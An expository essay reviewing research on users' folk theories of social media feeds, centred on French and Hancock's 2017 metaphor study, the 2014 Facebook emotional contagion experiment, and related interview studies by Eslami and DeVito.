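# Megan French and Jeff Hancock on folk theories of social media feeds

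## What a folk theory is, and why Hancock began to study them

A folk theory is a belief about how something works that people hold without formal instruction. They use it to explain the thing and to decide how to act. Most people have a folk theory of the common cold, and many have one of the economy. Researchers in human–computer interaction use the idea to study what people think about social media, particularly the feed, the stream of posts that a platform shows each user. Jeff Hancock, a communication scholar at Stanford, and Megan French, then a doctoral student there, did some of the early work. In *What's the Folk Theory?*, French and Hancock (2017) collected metaphors for Facebook's News Feed and for Twitter from thousands of people and reduced them to four theories: the rational assistant, the unwanted observer, the transparent platform and the corporate black box. Their research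 grew out of a 2014 scandal for which the public partly blamed Hancock.

Friends and followed pages produce far more posts than one person can read, so a platform has to choose which to show. In 2014, Facebook typically had about 1,500 items it could display when someone logged in, and it showed about 300, according to The New York Times' *Facebook Tinkers With Users' Emotions in News Feed Experiment* (2014). Software makes the choice, which researchers call algorithmic curation. The software gathers the candidate posts, estimates how relevant each will be to the user, puts the most relevant near the top and leaves many out. *How Fake News Affect Trust in the Output of a Machine Learning* (2020) reports that Facebook names three main signals for the estimate: who posted the item, what type of content it is, and the interactions with it. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always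 assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]*, put the total number of factors at close to 100,000.

Users can't see how a feed's algorithm chooses what to show them. Eslami and Karahalios, in a 2017 abstract in the Social Science Research Council's collection, say companies hide this to protect their intellectual property and to make the service feel effortless. Someone who suspects that a friend's post is missing cannot easily confirm it from the feed, since the friend may not have written one. In their 2014 paper *A Path to Understanding the Effects of Algorithm Awareness*, Hamilton, Karahalios and colleagues asked how much users knew about such filters, and noted that scholars commonly have no access to the algorithms either.

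### The emotional contagion experiment

The experiment that brought all this to public notice ran for one week in January 2012. Adam Kramer of Facebook worked on it with Jamie Guillory and Hancock, both then at Cornell. They wanted to know whether emotions spread between people who only read each other's posts. Facebook changed the feeds of 689,003 people who used the site in English (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014, *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*). It withheld some posts containing positive words from one group and some posts containing negative words from another. Each such post had a 10% to 90% chance, depending on the user, of being left out each time the user viewed the feed. Facebook added no posts, and the withheld ones remained on the friends' own pages. Comparison groups lost a similar share of posts at random. Word-counting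 software then measured the emotional tone of the more than three million posts that the users wrote.

People who saw fewer positive posts used fewer positive words, by about one word in a thousand, and slightly more negative ones. The pattern reversed for people who saw fewer negative posts. The effects were tiny. None exceeded 0.02 on Cohen's d, which compares a difference with the ordinary spread between people, and psychologists conventionally call 0.2 small. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock anticipated the objection that the effects were small, arguing that at Facebook's scale even the smallest would amount to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day.

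People were upset when the press took up the paper in late June 2014, even though the effect was small. The researchers had not asked the 689,003 users for permission. They had treated Facebook's Data Use Policy, which every user accepts on opening an account, as informed consent. Verma, editor-in-chief of the journal that had published the paper, wrote in an *Editorial Expression of Concern* that Facebook had broken no rule that applied to it, but that its practices might not have been fully consistent with informed consent and the chance to opt out. Hancock had thought the risk minimal. According to the summary of his account in PressThink's *Why do they give us tenure?* (2014), he reasoned that Facebook's algorithm changes feeds all the time, and far more drastically, so another slight change would do no harm, but that reasoning can reassure only people who know about the algorithm.

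At a Microsoft Research panel on 14 July 2014, Hancock described the reaction. *MSR Faculty Summit 2014 Ethics Panel Recap* (Gray, 2014) includes the transcript. He had received a couple of hundred emails from around the world. Facebook users very commonly wrote that they were furious that anyone had dared to manipulate their news feed. Others told him how much the feed mattered to them, including one who had learned from it that a good friend's father had died. Hancock concluded from the fury that users had no sense that the feed was "anything other than an objective window into their social world". He drew on the media scholar Tarleton Gillespie's explanation that people have a metaphor for the postal service, which delivers messages without tampering, and one for the newsroom, where editors choose what will interest readers, but no stable metaphor for the feed. French and Hancock later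 asked people for metaphors, which looks like a direct attempt to find out what they had instead.

### Did people take the feed for a window?

The emails are weak evidence for a claim about users in general. A couple of hundred people chose to write, at a time when more than 800 million used the News Feed daily, and someone who already knew that Facebook ranked posts had less reason to write. Their anger is also ambiguous, because a person may know that Facebook filters her feed for relevance and still object when researchers filter it to change her mood. In other emails, many people asked Hancock why this study had caused an outcry when similar ones had not. He concluded that it had offended people's sense of autonomy, because emotions are special, and that explanation doesn't require them to have believed the feed was unfiltered.

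Jay Rosen, the journalism professor who writes PressThink, heard Hancock give much the same talk in New York that October and was not convinced. He was shocked that a communication scholar would be surprised that users took their feeds personally, and wrote that a researcher ought to know that much about people before experimenting on them. In the comments under his post, he suggested that Hancock spend the next few years interviewing users of social platforms to find out where he had gone wrong. Rosen seems right about how much the feed meant to people, and Hancock had largely conceded the point. Rosen's criticism is weaker when it comes to what users believed about filtering. Researchers had only begun to measure those beliefs in 2014, and Eslami and colleagues were surprised by what they found when they did.

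In *Unexpected expectations*, Hallinan, Brubaker and Fiesler (2019) analyzed 2,790 reader comments on 20 articles about the experiment in American and British outlets. They began by asking what had bothered people, then coded each comment and built themes from the codes. Some commenters were dismayed that Facebook ran experiments at all, a theme the researchers call "Living in a lab". "Manipulation anxieties" covers fears about Facebook's power over minds and elections. Hancock's window appears in this theme, among commenters who had assumed that Facebook chose posts by some fair and objective standard. They were upset that the News Feed had any algorithm, quite apart from the experiment. The commenters under "Wake up, sheeple" were not surprised. They saw the experiment as proof of what they had long thought of Facebook, and many said they did not use it. Those under "No big deal" were not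 surprised either, but they saw nothing wrong and explained to the other commenters that software companies constantly test variants on their users.

So some people did hold the belief, but far from everyone did. The comments cannot show how common it was, because commenters select themselves just as email writers do, one article alone supplied 850 of the comments, and an analysis by themes does not produce proportions. Unlike Hancock's inbox, though, the comments include people who had no grievance to send him. A reader poll in The Guardian, which Hallinan and colleagues cite, is no more representative, but it points the same way, since 61% said the study had surprised them and many others were not surprised.

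Eslami and colleagues interviewed 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois, about their feeds. They recruited participants to roughly match the US population in gender, age, race and socioeconomic status. They asked indirectly whether participants knew about the filtering, for example by having them imagine that a friend called Sarah had shared a public story and say whether it would appear in their feed. Twenty-five of the 40 (62.5%) did not know that Facebook hid anything. They thought that if they missed a post, they had scrolled too fast or visited too rarely. Most of the 15 who did know had worked it out by noticing that they saw some friends far more than others, or by reasoning that with so many friends there had to be a filter. How long people had been on Facebook made no difference, but all seven who managed a Facebook page or group knew, apparently because Facebook shows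 these managers how many people each post reaches.

Eslami and colleagues built a program, FeedVis, that showed users their actual feed beside everything their friends had posted. Some participants who had not known about the filtering found that a friend they thought had gone quiet had been posting all along. A few had taken the silence to mean that they and the friend were not close. Many were angry at first, but by the end of the session more than half of the 40 participants had come to appreciate the filter, mainly because much of what it hid was not relevant to them.

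Emilee Rader and Rebecca Gray published nearly the opposite number in the same year. They asked people in an online survey whether the News Feed showed them every post their friends created, and over 60% gave answers implying that it made them miss some, according to *Friend Network as Gatekeeper* (2020). The results conflict less than they seem to, because asking people whether they see every post invites the thought that they might not, while the question about Sarah does not. The samples also differ, and the sample of 40 was small and not random. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way. Neither study gives a reliable share for Facebook's users as a whole, but together they make it hard to believe that nearly everyone, or nearly no one, thought the feed showed every post.

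### Folk theories, mental models and mere awareness

People can know that a feed is filtered without understanding how the filter works. In a 2018 Pew Research Center survey quoted by beSpacific, 53% of American adults on Facebook said they did not understand why certain posts and not others appeared in their feed. Researchers therefore began to ask what people thought the filter did, and they used the term "folk theory" without quite agreeing on its meaning. *The Algorithm and the User* (DeVito, Hancock and colleagues, 2018), a paper for a panel at CHI, the main conference on human–computer interaction, lists four definitions.

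The strictest definition comes from anthropology. For Susan Gelman and Cristine Legare (2011), a folk theory is intuitive, causal and explanatory, and people build such theories to make sense of what goes on around them and to act on it. The cognitive scientist Frank Keil's (2010) definition is much looser: a way of understanding the world that arises informally and does not directly reflect instruction in scientific principles. In *First I "like" it, then I hide it*, Eslami, Karahalios and colleagues (2016) found ten folk theories among 40 Facebook users. They define folk theories as "non-authoritative conceptions of the world" that develop among non-professionals and circulate informally. DeVito, Gergle and Birnholtz (2017) define them as "intuitive, informal theories" that individuals develop to explain the effects of technological systems.

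All four definitions treat a folk theory as informal knowledge, and all four allow it to be right. They differ on whether it must involve causes. Only Gelman and Legare use the word "causal", but DeVito, Gergle and Birnholtz require a folk theory to explain a system's effects, and it is hard to see how anyone could do that without some cause in mind. The definitions from Keil and from Eslami's group could include a belief that names no cause. Gelman and Legare and DeVito's group also require the knowledge to be intuitive, which the other two definitions do not. If a user carefully tested her feed for a month and reached a view of it, that view would satisfy Keil's definition, but it's doubtful that it would be intuitive.

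The dispute over whether a folk theory must explain causes matters for French and Hancock because they worked from metaphors. Someone who likens the feed to a spy has described how it feels to be subject to it, but has not yet said what makes a given post appear. On the strict definition, that is at most the beginning of a folk theory. In *How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds* (2018), an interview study, DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues, including French and Hancock, take the middle position that folk theories aim to explain causes, do not always succeed, and are often fragmentary. This position seems the most usable. DeVito (2021) describes folk theories simply as the causal explanations that people naturally try to form.

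Folk theories are similar to mental models. DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues describe a mental model as a functional blueprint of how a user thinks a system works, and folk theories as less formal, less mechanistic and broader, guiding beliefs about the system as a whole. A user has a mental model of the News Feed if she can describe how it collects friends' posts, scores each by author and number of likes, sorts them and cuts the list. She is acting on a folk theory if she believes that Facebook rewards people who keep interacting, and comments on her sister's posts so that she keeps seeing them. The boundary isn't sharp. DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues' own example of a simple folk theory, the belief that commenting on people's posts makes more of their posts appear, could easily be part of a mental model.

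A person can be aware of an algorithm without having a theory of it to act on. One of Eslami's participants, who had more than 900 friends, felt that only about 30 of them showed up and knew that "there's something going on", but not what. Another participant believed that Facebook stops showing people a user doesn't interact with, and sometimes ignored friends on purpose to make them disappear. Beliefs like these still don't cover all of a feed's effects on its users. Participants in *The Ranking Effect* (2025) rarely named a post's rank as a reason for choosing it on Reddit's r/popular page, yet rank strongly influenced their choices.

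### The Stanford privacy project

Hancock's question became part of a Stanford research project, *Folk Theories of Cyber-Social Systems and their Implications for Privacy*, which listed French and Hancock's paper among its publications. The project starts from the claim that many people had believed the News Feed was unfiltered, which is about as far as the evidence goes. It defines a cyber-social system as one in which software shapes dealings between people, such as the News Feed or Uber's hiring algorithms. The researchers proposed to find out what folk theories people hold about such systems, and then whether people's privacy behaviour directly reflects those theories. If it does, a person who shares too much may be acting sensibly on a wrong idea of who will see what they share.

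The last step in the plan was to design interventions that would "nudge users' folk theories". A follow-up by Eslami and colleagues gives some reason to think this could work. They wrote to their participants two to six months after showing them the filter. Of the 30 who replied, 21 said they had begun to manipulate what they saw, mostly through settings or by changing how they interacted with friends. One had left Facebook because she felt it had lied to her. These are self-reports from a small group with no comparison group, but they suggest that a new belief about a feed can change how people use it.

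It is less clear which beliefs the nudge should encourage. Researchers outside the company do not know the feed's actual rules, so they can more safely correct a plain error, such as the belief that the feed shows everything, than supply a true theory in its place. Deliberately changing people's beliefs is also a kind of manipulation, which is awkward for a project that took the contagion scandal as its leading example. DeVito, Hancock and colleagues acknowledged in their panel paper that research into users' understanding can produce knowledge used to support people or to manipulate them.

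## The 2017 study and its four folk theories

Correcting or nudging folk theories requires first knowing which ones people hold. To find out, French and Hancock asked users what the News Feed is like, a method called metaphor elicitation. Many users cannot explain how the feed chooses posts, but they can often compare it to something, and the comparison may reveal beliefs they would have trouble stating directly. Market researchers had earlier used the method in interviews to learn how customers saw things. French and Hancock used it in surveys large enough for statistical analysis.

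They ran three studies. In Study 1, 3,375 people supplied metaphors for the News Feed and for Twitter. In Study 2, with 1,547 participants, the researchers sorted the metaphors using factor analysis, a statistical method that groups survey items whose answers rise and fall together. In Study 3, with 1,597 participants, they repeated the sorting and examined what each group of metaphors meant.

### Collecting the metaphors

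Study 1 was a wikisurvey, a questionnaire whose list of answers grows as people add to it. Bullock, Landay and Bernstein (2026) report in *Comparing Design Metaphors and User-Driven Metaphors for Interaction Design* that the list began with seed metaphors, and that participants picked one or entered their own to show how they thought the feeds worked.

The seeds help because most people find it hard to invent a metaphor on demand. But they also steer the answers, since a person may choose a comparison they would never have thought of because it is on the screen and seems about right. Bullock and colleagues took more care to avoid this when they collected metaphors for Twitter, YouTube and ChatGPT in 2024. Their participants practised on public parks and saw examples about digital cameras, so that no example would suggest an answer about the platform. They collected fewer metaphors as a result,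 with 188 usable ones for Twitter from about 100 people.

### From metaphors to factors

A survey like Study 1 produces a long list in which many entries mean nearly the same thing. Factor analysis shortens the list by grouping entries that people tend to rate similarly. In an invented example, several hundred people rate how well the metaphors "spy", "stalker", "butler" and "secretary" fit the News Feed. People who rate "spy" highly tend to rate "stalker" highly too, with a correlation of 0.7, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. "Butler" and "secretary" also correlate at 0.7. The correlation between metaphors from different pairs, such as "spy" and "butler", is only 0.1.

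To find how few underlying dimensions could account for these ratings, the analyst first calculates the eigenvalues of the table of correlations. Each metaphor contributes one unit of variation, for a total of four, and each eigenvalue is the number of units that one dimension covers. Here the eigenvalues are 1.9, 1.5, 0.3 and 0.3, so the first two dimensions cover 3.4 of the four units, or 85%. Analysts commonly keep only dimensions with eigenvalues above 1, because a dimension below that covers less variation than a single metaphor contributes, which leaves two factors here.

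The two factors are hard to interpret at first. The larger one is a general tendency to rate all four metaphors high or low, and the other sets "spy" and "stalker" against "butler" and "secretary". The analyst therefore rotates the factors so that each correlates strongly with only one pair, which leaves the total variance they explain unchanged. "Spy" and "stalker" now correlate at about 0.92 with one factor and 0.05 with the other, and the reverse holds for "butler" and "secretary". The calculation doesn't name the factors, so the analyst chooses names based on what each pair has in common, perhaps "the snoop" and "the servant".

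The factors group metaphors, so they don't show that users divide into those who think the feed is a snoop and those who think it is a servant. Sorting people into types takes a different method, such as cluster analysis. Everyone in the example has a score on both factors, and because the correlation between the pairs is slightly positive, someone who thinks "spy" fits is a little more likely than average to think "butler" fits too. The two metaphors are compatible, since a butler also observes the people he serves. One person may therefore hold several of French and Hancock's theories at once, which agrees with the finding from cognitive science, cited by DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues, that folk theories can coexist.

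Factors also don't show how common a belief is. If everyone in the example had rated "spy" and "stalker" one point lower, the correlations and factors would be the same. French and Hancock call their four folk theories "primary", but factor analysis alone cannot establish that these are the ones most people believe.

The repeat in Study 3 matters because any sample contains some chance correlations and analysts have some freedom in deciding how many factors to keep. A grouping that reappears with new participants is less likely to be an accident. French and Hancock also examined each theory's semantic dimensions, the scales of meaning on which a metaphor or theory can be placed. Psychologists have measured meaning this way since the 1950s, when Charles Osgood had people place words on scales such as good to bad, strong to weak and active to passive. A spy and a butler may know equally much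 about a household, but a scale from good to bad would probably separate them where a scale of knowledge would not.

### The four theories

French and Hancock identified the four theories, but the account here of what each implies about the system's motive, openness and usefulness is inferred from the theory's name.

If the News Feed is a rational assistant, it works for the user. It picks posts because the user will want them, and it has reasons for its choices, which makes it useful and fairly predictable. It need not be open, since few people ask a good assistant to explain how it does its work. The unwanted observer may know the same things about the user, but the user never asked for its attention. The name suggests that the observer watches for someone else's purposes and that the user cannot watch it in return. It suggests very little about whether the feed is useful, and nothing about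 the order in which posts appear.

The transparent platform theory is closest to the "objective window" that Hancock inferred from his angry emails, but the word "transparent" is ambiguous. A feed could be transparent because people see straight through it to their friends, or because they can see how it works. A heavily filtered feed with every choice explained would be transparent only in the second sense. In both senses, the system has no hidden motive and is useful mainly for what other people put on it.

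This may also be the theory that users were least likely to have come up with themselves. In *The Platform Metaphor, Revisited*, Gillespie (2017) writes that companies such as YouTube and Facebook were starting to call themselves platforms around 2010 when addressing users, advertisers and investors. He argues that the metaphor serves their business. Bullock and colleagues found the headline "Twitter is your window to the world" on Twitter's site in early 2016. Someone who described Twitter as a window a few months later could have been repeating an advertisement. By 2024 the window metaphor had become less convincing, and one of Bullock and colleagues' participants called Twitter a curtain over a window on a sunny day.

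A corporate black box hides its workings by definition, and the word "corporate" adds a motive, presumably profit. People can hold this theory and still find the feed useful, since many enjoy products whose makers they distrust. Here too, the name may come partly from scholars, who already used the phrase often. The legal scholar Frank Pasquale, for example, had published *The Black Box Society* in 2015. The Hedgehog Review's *Beyond the Reveal* warns that calling Facebook's algorithm a black box steers researchers toward a particular kind of analysis, and the phrase could also influence researchers who are naming a factor.

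Factor analysis separated the "transparent" metaphors from the "black box" ones, although the two sound like opposites. If they were two ends of one scale, people who rated one kind high would rate the other low, and the analysis would normally yield a single factor with the two kinds at opposite ends. The separation suggests that some people see the feed as a bit of both, perhaps because they can see their friends' posts clearly but can't see the company at all. This inference isn't safe, because opposites can also split into two factors when some respondents rate everything high.

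### What the algorithm does and what kind of thing it is

Other researchers studying folk theories at about the same time produced quite different lists. *First I "like" it, then I hide it*, the 2016 study of 40 Facebook users by Eslami, Karahalios and colleagues, identified ten theories. Quartz's *Facebook's news feed algorithm is so mysterious* lists all ten with participants' remarks. Most name something that makes a post more or less likely to appear. The personal engagement theory holds that people see more of the friends they interact with. Other theories involve a post's overall popularity, its format (one participant thought that plain text reached more people than photos), its originality, how similar the user and the friend are, how recently they became friends, how much the friend posts, or the user's own settings. One theory holds that the choice is random.

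The remaining theory, which the researchers named the Eye of Providence, is the exception because it describes what sort of thing Facebook is, as all four of French and Hancock's theories do, rather than explaining why one post appears and another does not. People who held it thought of Facebook as "powerful, perceptive, and ultimately unknowable", which resembles a blend of the unwanted observer and the corporate black box.

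The difference in method probably explains much of the difference in results. Eslami's group interviewed people before, during and after showing them displays of what the algorithm had selected, and reported that participants who saw hints of how it worked could quickly develop theories. Some of the ten theories may therefore have formed during the session. For example, the participant who thought new friends got priority was trying to explain why a recent friend appeared in the "mostly shown" column of the researchers' display. People who are asked only for a metaphor have no such display to explain.

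In *Algorithms ruin everything*, DeVito, Gergle and Birnholtz (2017) studied tweets instead of questioning users. In February 2016 BuzzFeed News reported, wrongly, that Twitter was about to replace its chronological timeline with one ordered by relevance, and users protested under the hashtag #RIPTwitter. The researchers collected 102,827 tweets in English, coded 10,050 by hand and trained software to classify the rest. Of the hand-coded tweets, 2,321 (23%) expressed some theory of the algorithm. The researchers called about 69% of those abstract. These tweets treated the algorithm as an outside force that would somehow affect the timeline, the opposite of chronological order, or whatever Facebook does. The other 31% were operational, meaning that they named a basis for selection: popularity, Twitter's own priorities, or relevance to the user.

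The operational theories resemble Eslami's. The abstract ones are closer to French and Hancock's because they treat the algorithm as a kind of thing, though a very vague one. The belief that Twitter would show people what Twitter wanted them to see closely resembles the corporate black box theory.

The tweets about relevance are the most instructive. Their writers believed much the same thing about the algorithm as someone who sees it as a rational assistant, that it would pick posts based on what they seemed to want, but they hated the idea. "Let me decide what I want to see," one wrote. Two people can therefore agree on what an algorithm does while one finds it helpful and the other finds it intrusive. French and Hancock's typology could separate these two people, whereas a list of causal theories would group them together.

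### Is a metaphor a theory?

The four folk theories probably do not count as theories under Gelman and Legare's strict, causal definition. *The Design and Operation of Digital Platform under Sociotechnical Folk Theories* (2023) shows how a theory in the strict sense can support predictions. The paper builds a computational model of users' beliefs about the causes and consequences of shadowbanning, in which a platform quietly limits who sees a user's posts. The model predicts when users will decide that they have been shadowbanned. The word "spy" alone does not provide enough to build such a model.

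A metaphor can also stand for more than one belief. In a study by Bullock and colleagues, some participants called YouTube a library because it holds so much, and others because one can learn so much there. A separate group of users rated how well each metaphor reflected their experience, from 1 to 5. "Community" averaged 3.47 for Twitter when the reason was that people share ideas there, and 2.16 when the reason was that censorship had stopped. If people rate only the word, the researcher cannot tell which belief they have in mind.

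A metaphor can also be a theory that yields predictions and guides action, and it can guide action well even when it is wrong. In a 1986 study that Quartz describes, Willett Kempton found that some people think of a home thermostat as a valve, like a tap from which heat flows. This implies that turning the dial further will bring more heat. The valve theory is less accurate than the rival view, that the thermostat is a switch which turns the heating on and off to hold a temperature. Yet people who believe the valve theory sometimes use less energy.

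Causal theories do not always guide action. When Eslami's group asked participants how they would change what appeared in their feeds, the participants drew on only two of the ten theories, personal engagement and the settings, and eight of the 40 could think of no way to do it.

DeVito, Gergle and Birnholtz rejected the strict definition of a folk theory as too narrow. They argue that a folk theory can be abstract or partial, need not describe a mechanism, and may include attitudes about a system's consequences. The unwanted observer clearly qualifies, because it implies that someone may use what a person does on the site against her wishes, and a person who believes that has a reason to post less. Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues, including Hancock, take a similar view in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020). They hold that metaphors go beyond a functional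 understanding of a system and shape what people expect from it. They also describe French and Hancock's work as extracting people's metaphors and then aggregating them into folk theories. On that description, a single metaphor is evidence of a theory, and the theory is the belief common to a group of metaphors.

This seems the best way to understand the 2017 paper, and it answers part of the objection. It matters less that "spy" is vague if "spy", "stalker" and a dozen similar words all point to one belief. But the shared belief still has to be useful, and a reasonable test is whether people draw predictions from it. Each of the four theories gives people some idea of how the system will treat them, such as whether it will serve their interests or somebody else's, but not much idea of which post will come next. French and Hancock found theories about the system's character, so researchers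 who want to know how people think it works need something like Eslami's interviews.

### How far the typology reaches

The paper has been on SSRN, an online repository of working papers, since February 2017. French and Hancock presented it that year at the International Communication Association's conference in San Diego. It appears never to have been published in a journal. Stanford's project page lists it only as an SSRN paper, alongside journal articles from the same project.

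A more serious limit is that factor analysis can only find groups among the metaphors that people rate. Suppose the invented example had a fifth metaphor, "lottery", for people who think posts appear at random, and it correlated at 0.1 with each of the other four. The third eigenvalue would be 0.96, and an analyst who keeps only values above 1 would still find two factors. Adding "roll of the dice", which correlates at 0.7 with "lottery" and 0.1 with the rest, would raise the third eigenvalue to 1.5 and produce a third folk theory, although no one's beliefs had changed. French and Hancock's typology has no random feed, while Eslami's group did find people who believed in one. Perhaps such people are rare, or perhaps the list had too few metaphors for them. Letting participants add their own metaphors gives some protection, but only if the additions reach the later surveys.

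Later metaphor studies show that the wording of the question matters too. In *Investigating Thai EFL Students' Metaphorical Perception on Social Media*, Kanokpermpoon (2025) asked first-year university students in Bangkok to complete the sentence "social media is like … because …". Of about 750 students on the course, 145 replied, comparing it to things such as a 7-Eleven, a Thai market and an Oreo frappe. Kanokpermpoon sorted the answers into six categories: personal space, society, information, communication, addiction and necessity. None of these categories concerns how a system selects posts, and addiction and necessity have no counterpart among French and Hancock's four folk theories. Kanokpermpoon also cites a 2021 study of Turkish teachers and parents in which addiction was the most frequent theme.

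The Thai results don't contradict the four theories, because a question about social media in general prompts people to think about their own habits, while a question about the News Feed does not. The students were also taking a course that included a lesson on metaphors and social media, and Kanokpermpoon grouped their answers without factor analysis. But the comparison suggests that the four theories are specific to the question French and Hancock asked, and would poorly describe what people think of social media as a whole.

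French and Hancock's design has a mismatch, because the News Feed is one feature of Facebook while Twitter is an entire service, including everybody on it. When Bullock and colleagues asked people for metaphors for their overall experience of Twitter, other users rated a chaotic town square highest, at 3.96 out of 5, followed by the wild west. A madhouse and a shield tied for third, the shield because people say things online that they would not say face to face. These metaphors are mostly about how people on Twitter behave, so any difference that French and Hancock found between their two systems might come from comparing a feature with a service. The mismatch makes it more impressive that the same four theories emerged for both, although less so if people saw much the same list of metaphors for each.

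The feeds have changed since the study. DeVito, Gergle and Birnholtz noted that after the #RIPTwitter protest, Twitter (now X) added only some small features to promote relevant tweets, so in early 2017 it was more reasonable to see Twitter as a transparent platform than to see the News Feed as one. Platforms constantly change the criteria by which they distribute posts, as DeVito wrote in 2021, and give users few cues about what has changed. French and Hancock's typology may well last longer than more detailed ones, because the belief that a feed is a corporate black box can survive updates that would falsify a more specific belief, such as that photos reach fewer people than text. But it would take a new survey to show whether the transparent platform is still among the four theories.

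## How people form and revise their theories of a feed

French and Hancock's surveys could show which metaphors people thought fitted a feed, but not how people had formed their beliefs about it. The pair studied that question with Michael DeVito, Jeremy Birnholtz and Sunny Liu. The five researchers interviewed 28 people about the platform they posted to most, which was Facebook for 12, Instagram for 10 and Twitter for six. The participants were aged 19 to 25 and came from in and around one large Midwestern university; most were students.

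Earlier studies had mostly focused on how people explained the posts they saw. This one focused on how people thought their own posts reached others, because self-presentation, the effort to shape how others see oneself, depends on those beliefs. Someone who wants her friends but not her parents to see a photo needs some idea of whose feeds it will appear in.

Early in each interview, the interviewer noted every criterion that the participant thought might decide who sees a post. The participant then got these criteria on separate cards and arranged them to show how they thought the platform worked. Most people made a ranked list or a rough flowchart and explained it card by card. The interviewer then added cards with factors from earlier research that the participant had not mentioned, such as location, celebrity status or the time of posting, and the participant revised the model. When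 people asked whether their ideas were right, the interviewers said they did not know.

### From a goal to a theory

The process that DeVito and colleagues propose starts with a goal. Twelve participants wanted to come across as authentic, nine wanted a polished image, and five were "peacekeeping", which meant offending as few people as possible. The other two claimed to have no goal.

A goal gives people a reason to look for information about the feed. Endogenous information is what a user learns about a platform from the platform itself, for example by noticing whose posts keep appearing. Exogenous information comes from outside the platform, such as from friends or the press. A magazine article about the News Feed is exogenous even if the user reads it on Facebook. Of the study's 28 participants, 89% used endogenous information and half used both kinds, so about 11 people used only endogenous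 information and about three used only exogenous information.

People then combine what they have found into a theory. One participant, P13, noticed in high school that strangers' posts appeared on Facebook when a friend had commented on them. P13 watched what happened after liking and commenting on posts, talked to friends, and was convinced when a boyfriend, who had learned it from Reddit, explained that Facebook filters posts by how often you like people's posts. Other participants filled gaps by guessing. P14 reasoned that Instagram makes money from celebrities and so puts their posts at the top.

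Finally, people post based on their theory. The response they get is new endogenous information, which may lead them to revise the theory and begin the process again.

P6, a student who had recently come from India, wanted to give friends back home an authentic picture of life in America, but P6's first Instagram photos got little attention. While searching the app for a soccer tournament, P6 noticed that the results seemed to depend on hashtags, and concluded that hashtags were the main factor in who sees a post. P6 began using them, and the posts got more attention, including from the friends P6 wanted to reach.

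The theory may well be wrong, because P6 had observed Instagram's search, which is poor evidence of how Instagram ranks posts in a feed. But hashtags could have brought viewers through search even if they did not affect the feed's ranking, so the theory could have worked for a reason P6 had not considered. Or perhaps the hashtags did nothing and the friends had become more interested. P6 had little reason to find out, since the obvious test was to post without hashtags and risk losing the audience. DeVito and colleagues call such a theory "good enough" because it helps its owner reach a goal.

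A folk theory of a feed is good enough until the platform changes. DeVito's dissertation, *Presenting the Self on Unstable Ground* (2020), examines how 25 people coped with such changes. Only three of them were "north star" theorists, who trace everything a feed does to one main factor. Those three noticed very few changes to algorithms.

### Do less skilled users depend on others?

DeVito and colleagues report that everyone who relied only on exogenous information had below-average web skills, and suggest that such people may have trouble reading the platform's cues. This group included roughly three of the 28 participants. If half of the 28 scored below average, three people picked at random would all do so about one time in nine.

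The evidence for the opposite pattern is stronger. All of the roughly 11 people who relied only on endogenous information scored above average, which would almost never happen by chance. But this further weakens the claim about the other three. About 14 of the remaining 17 people were below average, so three picked at random from that group would all be below average more than half the time.

Even the stronger pattern is tentative, because the researchers noticed it while reading the interviews and were looking at several other traits too. People also rate their own understanding of internet terms on the skills index, so a confident person may both score high and say that she worked out the feed by herself. The study gives some evidence that skilled users can manage without outside help, but hardly any that people who depend on friends and articles are unskilled.

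### Malleability or compliance?

DeVito and colleagues judged 60.7% of the theories malleable and 28.6% rigid, and could not judge the other 10.7%. They based these judgments on how confident people were, how they described their posting, and how consistent they were in the card sort. P30, who claimed to understand 10% to 20% of the News Feed, tripled the number of factors in their model after seeing the new cards. P10 stated a theory as fact but called it a guess when the interviewer challenged it. P5 rejected every new card and trusted only personal observation. Other people with rigid theories also tended to rely on what they had seen on the platform.

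Some of this malleability may be politeness. When a researcher hands someone a card marked "location", it is natural to suppose that location matters. The interviewers tried to prevent this by describing the new cards only as factors that often come up in discussion, and by telling people to use as few as they liked. But they also asked people to adjust their models to include the new factors. Adding factors is also a weak kind of revision, because P30 could triple the list without giving up any belief.

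P21, an exchange student from Singapore, turned down the location card because Instagram did not favor posts from friends in the United States over those from friends at home. This suggests that at least some participants weighed the cards on their merits. A better test would include a decoy card, such as the phone's battery level, and check a month later which additions participants still accepted. The researchers interviewed each person once and took all the extra cards from earlier studies, so the 60.7% is best read as the share of people who would revise a theory in an interview. The share who would do so in daily life is probably lower.

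### When the platform changes

DeVito followed 25 LGBTQ+ users for seven weeks in the summer of 2019, which gives better evidence of how people revise their theories outside interviews. Stigma makes it more important for these users to know who will see a post. The participants completed a different task each week, such as listing changes they had noticed or writing to a platform's chief executive. They also drew how their posts reached people, a method DeVito chose partly because it did not confine them to factors the researchers already knew.

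DeVito (2021), in *Adaptive Folk Theorization as a Path to Algorithmic Literacy on Changing Platforms*, revises the 2018 model. Searching for information and making sense of it now form a separate loop, in which people form a provisional theory, check it and search again. The model also accounts for how complex a person's theorizing is. At the simplest level, people know that some system is at work (one participant drew it as "internet magic"), and at the next they name an effect, such as choosing posts. More complex theorists name several factors that the system weighs, and a few also give the order in which it applies them. DeVito found that people who named several factors adapted more successfully, but cautions that a complex theory can be entirely wrong.

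The third addition is "platform spirit", a user's sense of what a platform is and what it is for. People generally tried to adapt to a change that respected this spirit. When a change violated it, most either left or, if they could not do without the platform, posted much less. Many participants named Tumblr's ban on adult content as a violation, since they had used the site to explore their identities. A few people strongly attached to a platform fought back instead. One believed that Facebook had begun to favor the friends she interacted with most, and liked old posts by neglected friends to confuse it. Another recruited nine friends to test whether the "love" reaction brought more posts than the "like". They decided that it did, but with three people using each reaction, ordinary differences between their feeds could have produced the same result.

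### Changeable theories and stable factors

French and Hancock found the same four factors in two separate samples, which is puzzling if people's theories have many parts and keep changing. One explanation is that the two methods elicit different levels of belief, with the cards eliciting beliefs about how the feed works and the metaphors eliciting beliefs about its character. A user could replace "likes" with "comments" in her model and still regard the feed as a rational assistant. DeVito supports this reading by describing French and Hancock's study as more about affect than mechanism, though the same paper also cites it as a source of theories about mechanism. P14's reasoning shows how the levels might connect, since a general view of Instagram as a business led to a specific belief about celebrities.

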